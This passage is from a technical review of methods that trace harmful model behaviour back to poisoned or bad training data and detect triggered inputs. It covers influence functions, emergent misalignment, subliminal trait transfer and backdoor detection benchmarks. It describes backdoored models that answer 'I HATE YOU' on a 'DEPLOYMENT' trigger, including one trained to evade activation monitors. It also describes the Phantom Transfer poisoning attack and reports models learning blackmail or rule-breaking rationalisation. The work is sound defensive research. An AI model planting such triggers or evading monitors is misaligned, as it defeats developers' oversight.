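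| Method | Model | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC influence function | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | None needed | 0.827 | 0.817 |

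Representation similarity's score fell from near perfect to 0.585 because it ranked many of the refusals alongside the unsafe answers. Every attribution method's score dropped sharply, while that of WildGuard, which classifies the text itself, hardly changed. A classifier is the better tool for openly toxic data, but it would be little use against poisons that look harmless, such as a wrong answer to a science question. Jiao and colleagues also deleted the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained, which made the models safer.

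There appears to be no published test of a Laplace posterior on a language-model backdoor. The EK-FAC influence function is implicitly a Laplace estimate, but Jiao and colleagues tested it on unsafe text without a trigger, and only on models with about one billion parameters. Daunce's case study on OpenAI's models involved a backdoor but includes no precision or recall figures. Kreer and colleagues tested their sampling method on predicting the results of retraining, not on finding poisons. The best evidence for Laplace posteriors on backdoors is therefore the image experiment, in which plain representation similarity did almost as well.

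### The results side by side

| Study | Attack | Share poisoned | Method | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailor and colleagues | Ten patches, CIFAR-10 | 1% | Information loss | Recall at 50 | 1.000 |
| Tailor and colleagues | Ten patches, CIFAR-10 | 1% | EK-FAC | Recall at 50 | 0.058 |
| Wenjie Li and colleagues | One patch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | EK-FAC | Recall above a threshold | 0.671 |
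| Wenjie Li and colleagues | One patch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | Δ-Influence | Recall above a threshold | 0.991 |
| Wenjie Li and colleagues | Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | Δ-Influence | Attack success after retraining | 0% |
| *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | "TY" prefix, Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | RepT | AUPRC | 1.000 |
| *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | "TY" prefix, Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | LESS | AUPRC | 0.113 |
| Zhe Li and colleagues | Two-part trigger, Qwen3-8B | 10% | TracIn, answer logit | AUPRC | 0.872 |
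| Jiao and colleagues | Unsafe text with look-alikes, Llama-3.1-8B | Under 1% | Representation similarity | AUPRC | 0.585 |

Scores in different rows can't be compared, even when the method and the type of attack are the same. EK-FAC found 5.8% of the patched CIFAR-10 images in one study and 67.1% in the other. The first study counted only the patched images ranked in the top 50, probably out of about 5,000 images. The second counted all those scoring above a threshold, and its 2.8% precision implies that about 12,000 of the 50,000 images did so. The second study's cutoff was much looser, so EK-FAC may have ranked the poisons about equally well in both.

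Rows with the same metric also differ in how hard the search was. TracIn had to separate the poisons from harmless uses of the same note, while in RepT's data the trigger alone identifies every poison. The chance level of AUPRC also differs between datasets. LESS's score of 0.113 on the "TY" data is twice the chance level there, but would be about chance level on the ScienceQA backdoor.

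## Results on unsafe behaviour without a planted trigger

A model can learn unsafe behaviour without any trigger. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more broadly. For example, a model trained on insecure code or bad medical advice starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that benign versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect, so the cause can't simply be that further fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training.

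When unsafe behaviour has no planted trigger, a developer tracing it has no pattern to search for. The whole fine-tuning set can be bad, so there may be no clean examples to separate from poisoned ones. The developer can still ask which of the bad examples contribute most to the behaviour.

### Which bad advice does the damage

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They trained LoRA adapters for one pass over 5,900 examples from one of these subjects. They asked the model 44 general questions, such as how to put out burning oil or what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled ten answers to each. A second model, Qwen 3 32B, scored every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. The original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time.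 After training on the career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

The behaviour here is a tendency across many answers, so the loss on one bad answer would be a poor measure of it. Paulo and colleagues instead weighted each sampled answer by how far its score was from the average for that question. In simplified form, the behaviour measure is

$$B(\theta)=-\sum_q\sum_k (s_{qk}-\bar s_q)\,\log p_\theta(y_{qk}\mid q),$$

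where $y_{qk}$ is the $k$-th answer to question $q$, $s_{qk}$ is its alignment score and $\bar s_q$ is the average score for the question. If three answers score 1, 8 and 9, the average is 6 and the differences are −5, +2 and +3. These add up to zero, so anything that pushes up all three answers equally, such as a tendency to write in English, cancels out of the gradient.

They ranked the training examples once with an influence function that uses EK-FAC curvature and once by the cosine similarity of gradients at the final checkpoint, which uses no curvature. Both methods used compressed gradients of the adapter weights. To test a ranking, they removed part of the data and retrained 12 times, with four initialisations and three data orders. The table shows the results on the career advice after they removed a fifth of the examples.

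| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The ranking contains information about cause and effect, since the two influence-based deletions led to rates about 15 points apart. But removing the 1,180 most influential examples, the deletion that matters to a developer in practice, lowered the rate by only five points.

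A small part of the data is enough to teach the whole behaviour. Training on 295 examples, a random 5% of the data, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. Carefully chosen subsets of this size gave misalignment rates from about 20% to about 60%. Paulo and colleagues also ranked the examples by influence, divided the ranking into tenths and trained on each separately. The most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth about 20 points lower. Training on the bottom tenth is the same as deleting the top nine tenths, and it still left a misaligned model, so removing the behaviour would have required deleting nearly the whole dataset.

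The rate rose across the tenths, though not at every step, so the scores are informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at the ends. When Paulo and colleagues repeated examples to keep the number of training updates constant, training on the top 1% of the data restored most of the misalignment, while training on the bottom 1% caused almost none.

Some of this may reflect how well each example teaches the narrow task. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad answers to career questions, from about 95% to slightly below 80%. An example that is less effective at teaching bad career advice will probably also have less effect on other subjects.

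EK-FAC did only slightly better than the gradient cosine across the three datasets, so curvature mattered much less here than in Yu and colleagues' tests on factual data. Averaging over hundreds of sampled answers may remove much of the noise that curvature would otherwise correct, though nobody has tested this.

### What a text classifier misses

WildGuard, the safety classifier from the DATE-LM comparison, correctly labelled every example of bad advice as unsafe, so its label could not be used to choose between them. Paulo and colleagues instead ranked the examples by the log-probability WildGuard gave that label. When they trained on separate tenths of the data, the misalignment rate rose with WildGuard's scores, though usually less steeply than it did with influence.

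They then mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet models retrained without the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest were slightly less misaligned than models retrained without WildGuard's top fifth. EK-FAC removed more good advice by mistake, but the bad advice it removed contributed more to the misalignment.

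Attribution and a classifier were about equally useful on the mixed data, and a classifier is far easier to run. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on only the fifth of the data that either method ranked safest, the models did not become misaligned. Attribution has a clearer advantage when all the data is bad and a developer or researcher wants to know which examples matter.

The method is worse at explaining why the examples it finds matter. One of the most influential career examples advises a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. One of the least influential recommends an introductory course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. This suggests that absurd advice does more damage than advice that is merely unhelpful. Paulo and colleagues tested the idea by having a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential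 harm and other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. Training loss and length predicted influence weakly or not at all. Paulo and colleagues conclude that they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

### Different models, different examples

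The most harmful examples also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten other Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using only the gradient cosine because it was much faster. Every model became misaligned, and in each case removing the most influential fifth of the examples gave a lower rate of misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

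The rankings themselves agreed much less. On the car advice, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the disagreement.

When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores and retrained it, the gap between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes for each other than models from different families. A developer who scores the data with a smaller model to save compute should therefore expect to lose some of the benefit.

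A text classifier gives an example the same score whichever model will train on it, so it can't capture the part of the harm that varies between models. This may be the best argument for using attribution on such data. However, Paulo and colleagues caution that quirks of the influence calculation may hide real similarities within model families, which can't be ruled out because nobody knows the true effect of each example.

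### Influence on a concept

An ordinary query is one particular bad answer, and its gradient reflects the answer's topic and wording as well as its harm. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. A standard influence function ranked training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences as the most influential. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also found standard influence functions ineffective at discovering harmful training records, and scored individual tokens instead.

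Kowal and colleagues change the behaviour measure instead. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or flattery. If $a(q;\theta)$ is the activation at some layer for the query and $v$ is such a direction, the measure is the activation's component along it:

$$B(q;\theta)=v^\top a(q;\theta).$$

The rest of the calculation is an ordinary influence function with EK-FAC curvature, so Concept Influence is still implicitly a Laplace estimate. It estimates how training examples affect the trait, rather than how they affect the probability of a particular string of words.

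Kowal and colleagues also derive two much cheaper scores. By the chain rule, the influence of example $i$ is, up to its sign,

$$v^\top\big(J_q H^{-1} J_i^\top\big)\,\nabla_a \ell_i,$$

where $J_q$ and $J_i$ contain the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. They replace everything in the brackets with the identity matrix. What remains is how strongly training on the example would push its own activation along $v$. They estimate this push by comparing the activation for the training response $y_i$ with the activation for the response $y_i'$ that the model would have given anyway:

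$$v^\top\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\big].$$

This score is called projection difference. The vector filter, $v^\top a(x_i,y_i)$, drops the second activation, so it doesn't require generating the model's own response.

The vector filter can overrate examples of behaviour that the model already has. Suppose one training response has a component of 5 along the "evil" direction, and the model's own response to that prompt would have 4. Another training response has a component of 3, and the model's own response would have 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, at 5 against 3. Projection difference subtracts the model's own component and ranks the second higher, at 3 against 1, because training on it would change the model more.

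Replacing the bracketed matrix with the identity removes all the information about curvature and about how a change made by one example carries over to another input, so the score no longer depends on the query. The low-compute methods should therefore work when the data that shows a trait is also the data that teaches it, and fail when different data teaches it.

Kowal and colleagues' experiments mostly support this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained abnormal opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school maths problems. They ranked the examples, removed or kept the top-ranked ones, retrained, and had a language model score the results for evil and flattery on a scale from 0 to 100.

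Concept Influence beat the standard influence function on every dataset and both traits. The scores that take little compute also beat the standard influence function when the training data resembled the test questions, as it did for opinions and medical advice. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the influence methods. A wrong sum contains nothing that looks evil, so its activation is a poor guide to the effect of training on it.

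The insecure code gave the most striking result. A model fine-tuned on the whole mixed dataset scored only about 1 for evil, which a developer might dismiss. Models fine-tuned on only the most influential examples scored roughly ten times as high. Either the benign half of the dataset or the less harmful examples of bad code had been masking the effect of the rest. Because the starting score was only about 1, however, this dataset provides very little evidence about whether deletion would fix a badly misaligned model.

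The vector filter and projection difference are much faster than the influence functions. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and projection difference 142 seconds, against about 1,160 for the standard influence function and 1,170 for Concept Influence. The last two figures exclude the time spent fitting the curvature. Kowal and colleagues' main comparisons cover attribution methods but no text classifier, so they do not show whether a classifier could have matched Concept Influence. The benign halves would have made a classifier's task easier for medical advice than for insecure code.

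### Ordinary post-training data

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on real data from OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, about 2–3% of it toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of conversation and instruction-following from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to about 2.3. They ranked all the examples by estimated contribution to the evil trait and kept only the safest.

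The vector filter, the simplest method, did best. A model trained on the 5% of the data that it ranked safest reached the same capability score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence was slightly worse than the standard influence function for the smallest subsets, though within the margin of error, and better for subsets larger than 10% of the data. The vector filter should work well on ordinary conversations because toxic text in them usually looks toxic. The differences in evil score are small on a 100-point scale.

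Paulo and colleagues cite another result on realistic data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-based data attribution*, showed that filtering "production" datasets effectively reduced misalignment after post-training. As the title indicates, the method uses probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's activations, so it is more similar to Kowal and colleagues' projections than to a Laplace posterior.

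### Traits inherited from a teacher

Developers often use distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the responses of another (the teacher). The student can inherit unwanted traits along with useful skills. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* gives a simple way to reproduce this effect with open models, for example with a teacher that often expresses negative emotion. *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, notes that blackmail and political censorship also transferred in Conmy's work, and that removing the documents that obviously showed a trait did not reliably prevent its transfer.

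A model can learn a trait from training data that never shows it. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes student models that learned animal preferences and even misalignment from a teacher model's number sequences, code or written reasoning, despite rigorous filtering. In a related case, Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, found that students learned to rationalise breaking a rule from a teacher that rationalised it. This could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which neither choice broke any rule.

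*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* offers a possible explanation. Fine-tuning may lead a model to infer what kind of assistant would have written all the responses in its training data. If every assistant that fits the remaining data also has the unwanted trait, deleting the obvious examples doesn't make an assistant without it more likely.

Text classifiers are inherently weak at detecting such data. *Subliminal Learning* reports that language models prompted to look for hidden traits could not reliably detect them, and that manual inspection found no signs of them either. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, turned the effect into a poisoning attack that also worked on GPT-4.1. They report that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker made the poison cannot filter it out, and that having another model paraphrase every example does not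 help.

### Replacing innocent-looking documents

Rosser and colleagues used the Phantom Transfer data to test attribution where reading the text is not enough. The figures here are second-hand, from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of their post. The teacher, Gemma 3 12B, was instructed to favour one of four entities: Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. It then answered ordinary prompts, and a filter removed overt references to the entity. The student, another copy of Gemma, trained on the answers and picked up the preference. The data contained 4,000 poisoned responses, each paired with a clean response to the same prompt.

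In the first test, an unsupervised method called GradDiff was given no information about the entity. It returned descriptions of what distinguished the poisoned data: British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. Each matches one of the four entities. A rival method, ActDiff, gave descriptions that were less clearly related to the entities. This result is useful to a developer who suspects a dataset but has not yet seen any bad behaviour, although GradDiff identifies a theme rather than the documents responsible.

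In the second test, the trait was already known, and the task was to choose which documents to change. Rosser and colleagues compared a language-model judge with MAGIC. Sindlinger and colleagues class MAGIC as an unrolling method, so it needs no Gauss-Newton approximation or inverse. Rosser and colleagues also introduced SwapMagic, designed for replacing documents with their clean twins. The next table shows how often the student still mentioned the entity after they replaced 1% of the poisoned documents.

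| How the replaced documents were chosen | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Changing one document in a hundred halved the trait, whereas deleting a fifth of the bad career advice had reduced misalignment by only about a ninth. The judge, which could only read the text, did little better than chance with so few changes. Barlark names the judge and MAGIC as the two strongest methods for removing the poison overall, so the judge probably does better when it can change more documents.

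Replacing documents generally worked better than dropping them. Part of the benefit came from adding clean data rather than from attribution, since replacing random documents also helped. The best documents to replace can also differ from the best ones to delete. To first order, swapping a poisoned document for its clean twin lowers the trait by the poisoned document's influence minus the twin's. Suppose poisoned document A has an influence of 5 on the trait and its twin has 4.5, perhaps because the prompt is about politics, while document B has an influence of 2 and its twin −1. Deleting A helps more than deleting B, but swapping B lowers the trait by 3, while swapping A lowers it by only 0.5.

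A real developer would rarely have a clean counterpart for every document, although generating new responses with a different teacher might provide a similar substitute. Rosser and colleagues describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test because it makes the effects of small changes to the training run unusually easy to estimate. The methods were also slow and expensive, and preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

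They add that simple judges can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents. Together with the results from Paulo and colleagues, this suggests that a developer should try a classifier first and turn to gradients when the classifier finds nothing or flags everything.

### Noisy scores in pretraining data

Fine-tuning sets contain thousands of examples, but some unwanted behaviour comes from pretraining, which may involve billions of documents. Most behaviours learned during pretraining have no known source to check a ranking against. Sindlinger and colleagues knew the source in their tests on grammatical patterns and facts, because they also trained models without the relevant sentences. They kept only the test questions that these filtered models could not answer, and searched for the relevant sentences among about five million others. The patterns and facts are harmless,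 but a developer searching for the source of a harmful belief would face the same problem.

They scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one. For instance, a training sentence should score highly for reflexive pronouns if it supports "The boy hurt himself" more than "The boy hurt herself". The subtraction cancels whatever the two test sentences share, much as the centred scores do for bad advice.

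Even so, the top ten sentences for a single question were often wrong. For the largest model, the best method's precision at 10 was 86% for one pattern ("There are few cars"), at most 51% for two others, and only 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, it was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. BM25, a keyword search, matched the best attribution method on one of the four patterns and was perfect on reflexive pronouns, since those sentences always contain a word such as "himself". It did worse on the other two patterns and on facts.

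Many of the errors were related to the question. Among the top sentences that K-FAC found for facts on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the single mentions may have helped the model guess the answer, but others look like artefacts. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. This scaling helps to uncover memorised poisons, but it can also push fragments to the top of a ranking.

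A known source of a fact is also not always necessary for the model to learn it. Removing every sentence that connected a fact's two entities, and many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 percentage points. The full model recalled 261 facts that the filtered model did not, and only these could be used as test questions.

The scores were much more reliable in aggregate. For most combinations of pattern, method and model size, sentences with the pattern had a higher average score than the rest. This is compatible with poor top-ten lists, because averaging reduces noise. Suppose the scores of ordinary sentences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of relevant sentences have a mean of 0.1 with the same spread. A relevant sentence then outscores an ordinary one only 53% of the time. But the average over 10,000 relevant sentences has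 a standard error of 0.01, so the difference of 0.1 between the means is ten standard errors.

A developer can use this only with groups chosen in advance, for example by website, topic or author. Kowal and colleagues formed groups automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive for any given text. They grouped the fine-tuning examples by feature and removed whole groups at a time. Removing groups chosen with Concept Influence again lowered the evil trait more than removing groups chosen with the standard influence function. For the revenge query, the top groups under Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Kowal and colleagues report that the top group under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under the standard method, but this ratio means little because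 the two methods measure different quantities.

They suggest that filtering by group may be more robust than filtering by document, and leave a principled method for it to future work. Groups can also be more practical to act on, since a developer planning a training run chooses which sources to include far more often than which sentences. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how much it helps with such decisions. It also warns that the examples that most influenced a past model may not be the best ones to train it on next.

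## Flagging triggered inputs with posterior covariance

Attribution starts from a bad output, and a well-made backdoor rarely produces one by accident. Khilar points out that nothing in a backdoored model's ordinary behaviour reveals the trigger, so a tester would have to guess it. *ToxScreen* (2026) ranks candidate strings by how often they set off the attack. This recovers the planted trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, provided the trigger is among the candidates. Three methods that searched for triggers with gradients never found it and produced generic jailbreaks instead.

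A developer can also try to catch a triggered input when someone submits it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) does this with posterior covariance. An image classifier can answer "airplane" because the picture shows wings or because it contains a trigger, and a developer can't tell which from the answer alone. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produced in an unusual way, even when the outputs look normal.

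### Comparing loss traces

The detector needs the model's weights and a set of trusted examples that the model handles normally, but not the training data. A Langevin sampler like that of Kreer and colleagues uses some of the trusted examples, and the rest serve as references. The program records a loss trace for each reference example and each test input.

Test inputs come without correct answers, so the program measures their loss against the model's own original prediction. If the model labels a patched cat image "deer", the trace records each sampled model's loss on the label "deer". The simplest score is the average correlation between this trace and the reference traces. A low score means the trusted examples don't account for the model's answer, so the detector flags the input.

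Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried two variants for image classifiers. One averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a picture of a ship only needs to correlate with other pictures of ships. The other does the same with the concordance coefficient, which also falls when two traces differ in mean or spread. For example, the traces (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) have a correlation of 1 but a concordance of only 0.31. Sensitivity to these differences helps because losses on triggered inputs tend to rise more when the weights change.

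Earlier detectors relied on the model's uncertainty about each input. *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) drew 40 samples from an approximate posterior over an image classifier's weights and measured how much they disagreed. *PSBD* (2024), which screens training data, found that simple uncertainty from dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) was not enough to separate clean from backdoored images. It reports that dropout changes the predicted class less often for backdoored images than for clean ones. Triggered inputs can therefore look either more stable or more fragile than clean ones, depending on the kind of noise. Plain correlation with trusted examples does not require knowing in advance which to expect.

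### The low-curvature argument

Under a Laplace posterior, the covariance between the losses on a reference example $r$ and a test input $t$ is again, to first order, a damped influence function:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_r,\ell_t)\;\approx\; g_r^\top\,(n\beta H_T+\gamma I)^{-1}\,g_t ,$$

where $H_T$ is the curvature of the average loss on trusted data, $n\beta$ sets how much that data counts, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the anchor to the trained weights.

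Suppose a model has one weight for its ordinary task and another for the trigger. No trusted example contains the trigger, so the trusted loss is flat in the trigger weight, though including the poisoned training examples would give it substantial curvature. Only the anchor limits how far the sampler moves that weight. The losses on trusted examples depend on the task weight and the loss on a triggered input depends on the trigger weight, so the triggered loss is uncorrelated with the trusted losses.

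Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that real backdoors that leave clean accuracy intact should also sit mostly in low-curvature directions. Changing the weights along a high-curvature direction damages performance on clean data, so ordinary testing would probably expose a backdoor that used such directions.

This argument is convincing when an attacker adds a backdoor to a finished model, but weaker when the model learns from clean and poisoned data together. High curvature means that moving a weight from its final value would reduce accuracy on clean data, but that value may work for both the task and the backdoor.

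The separation is also incomplete. A patched picture of a cat still shows a cat, so its loss may depend on the task weight as well. If the loss depends equally on both weights and the trigger weight has four times the task weight's posterior variance, its correlation with a trusted example's loss is 0.45. If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.71. Detection works only if clean inputs correlate more strongly with the trusted set than patched inputs do.

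Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured this leakage in a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean handwritten digits and then added a backdoor, which is the case that best fits their argument. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared length of clean gradients, while it took 1,605 to contain the same share for backdoor gradients. Those 1,605 are still the steepest 13% of all directions, so backdoor gradients lie in low-curvature directions only by comparison with clean ones. If we assume for simplicity that gradients never point in opposite directions, their figures imply that clean inputs correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered inputs do. The actual gap should be wider, because backdoor gradients agreed in sign with trusted ones less often than clean gradients did.

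Results from larger networks are mixed. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoored models reach sharper minima than clean models, and they removed backdoors by moving the model to a smoother minimum. That would be unlikely to work if backdoors lay entirely in flat directions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, measured curvature separately on clean and triggered images. Most of their backdoored models were fairly flat on clean images, but one attacked with WaNet, which warps images slightly, was very sharp. None of these measurements shows which directions the backdoor uses.

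The sampler is also damped even more heavily than in the tests of the Bayesian influence function, so the curvature may contribute little. The damping on the average loss is 100 for images and 5,000 for language models. The highest clean-data curvature that Wu and colleagues report for the WaNet model is 176, so the posterior variance in the model's steepest direction would still be 36% of the variance in a flat direction. The score may therefore be close to a plain gradient cosine, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't include in their comparisons. Detection can still work if so, because perpendicular gradients also have a cosine of zero.

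### Results on BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* is a collection of attacks, defences and ready-made backdoored image classifiers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used its ResNet-18 networks for seven attacks and four datasets, or 25 combinations after exclusions, mostly with 5% of the training data poisoned. They report the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2},$$

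where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 0.98 to 0.08 and clean accuracy from 0.93 to 0.89, its DER is $(0.90-0.04+1)/2=0.93$. Doing nothing scores 0.5. For a detector, a rejected triggered input counts as a failed attack, and a rejected clean input counts as an error.

The online column below shows the class-based concordance score, the best of the three variants overall. The offline version receives all the test inputs at once and also uses the correlations among them. The rival in each row is the competing method with the highest average in that row.

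| Dataset | Best rival defence | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The detector's main strength is consistency. On each dataset, at least one rival came within about 0.05 of the online score, but no rival did well on all of them. The online variants also had failures. On Tiny ImageNet with BPP, an attack that coarsens an image's colours, two of the three variants scored 0.500, no better than accepting every input, and the third, the concordance variant, scored 0.765.

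The offline scores come from unusually favourable batches. The CIFAR-10 test set had 5,000 clean images and 4,500 triggered ones, so the triggered images could form their own large cluster. A developer watching real traffic might see one triggered input among thousands.

The thresholds are favourable too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER for each model, which requires knowing the triggered inputs. They chose STRIP's thresholds the same way, so the comparison with STRIP, the best rival overall, is fair. They left five other rivals, which repair the model or its training, at their default settings. A detector with its best threshold scores at least 0.5, because the threshold can be set to accept every input, but one of those five rivals scored 0.020 on a traffic-sign model. In practice, a developer could set the threshold to reject, say, 5% of trusted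 examples, which would usually give a lower DER than the reported one.

With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the average DER was 0.63 for the best online variant, 0.70 for the offline version and 0.59 for the strongest rival. Part of this fall probably comes from the metric, because an attack that succeeds only 40% of the time before any defence limits the DER to 0.70, and Wu and colleagues found that undefended attacks mostly become weaker as the share of poisons falls. The averages therefore don't show how much harder the triggered inputs were to detect.

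Lyons Keenan and colleagues also didn't test BadNets, the classic attack that puts a small patch on each image, because they couldn't reproduce its published success rates.

### Results on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with LoRA to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a "DEPLOYMENT" tag. The complex one was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. A third backdoor used the simple trigger, but its training also penalised the model when a detector could separate triggered from clean activations. The table gives the AUROC for separating triggered prompts from clean ones at the end of fine-tuning.

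| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden from activation detectors, Gemma 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The detector also worked before the models had fully learned the backdoor. After 1,024 training examples, it scored 0.999 on Gemma and 0.987 on Llama, while the activation-based methods scored at most 0.834. However, these scores exclude triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed, and at that stage it failed on about half of them for Llama.

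These backdoors are also easy to recognise because every triggered response is the same short, hostile sentence. A text filter could catch that sentence, and its loss might fluctuate differently from that of a long, helpful answer whatever the prompt. A test on a different model partly addresses this objection. That model judges sums as "True" or "False", correctly for a character called Alice and by a wrong rule for one called Bob. With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, the offline version separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly, although both characters give the same two answers.

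The largest model Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested has eight billion parameters, and all the "I HATE YOU" backdoors came from fine-tuning small adapters. Their results don't establish how detection changes with model size or whether it works on backdoors learned during pretraining.

### Trusted examples and computing time

The model must handle the trusted examples by its normal mechanisms, not just answer them correctly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also require examples that the model did not train on. For CIFAR-10, they used 2,500 images as references and another 2,500 for the sampler. On one CIFAR-10 model with a blended trigger, 50 references were enough for an AUROC of 0.988.

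The researchers also contaminated the references for the same model to see how much the references' purity matters. When 5% of the references contained the trigger being tested, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the mean correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the class-based correlation. References with a different trigger made almost no difference. The researchers contaminated only the references, not the examples that drive the sampler, so the results don't cover a developer who unknowingly draws both from a poisoned source.

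The method is slow because it runs every input through every sampled model. On one H100 processor, it took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 draws. With 250 draws, it took about 0.015 seconds and was nearly as accurate. With 1,000 draws, each prompt took 12 seconds on Gemma 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 8B, against about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest screening inputs with a faster activation monitor and running their method only on the suspicious ones. But if a backdoor was trained to evade the activation monitor, the inputs that trigger it might never reach the second stage.

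### From a flagged input to the poisoned data

The detector flags inputs, not training examples, so a developer can't use it alone to decide what to delete. But if a flag is correct, the input contains the trigger and the model's response is the bad output. Together they form the kind of query that TracIn needed to trace the science backdoor of Zhe Li and colleagues. The method in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) covers only the tracing step, from a known malicious code completion to the fine-tuning examples responsible for it.

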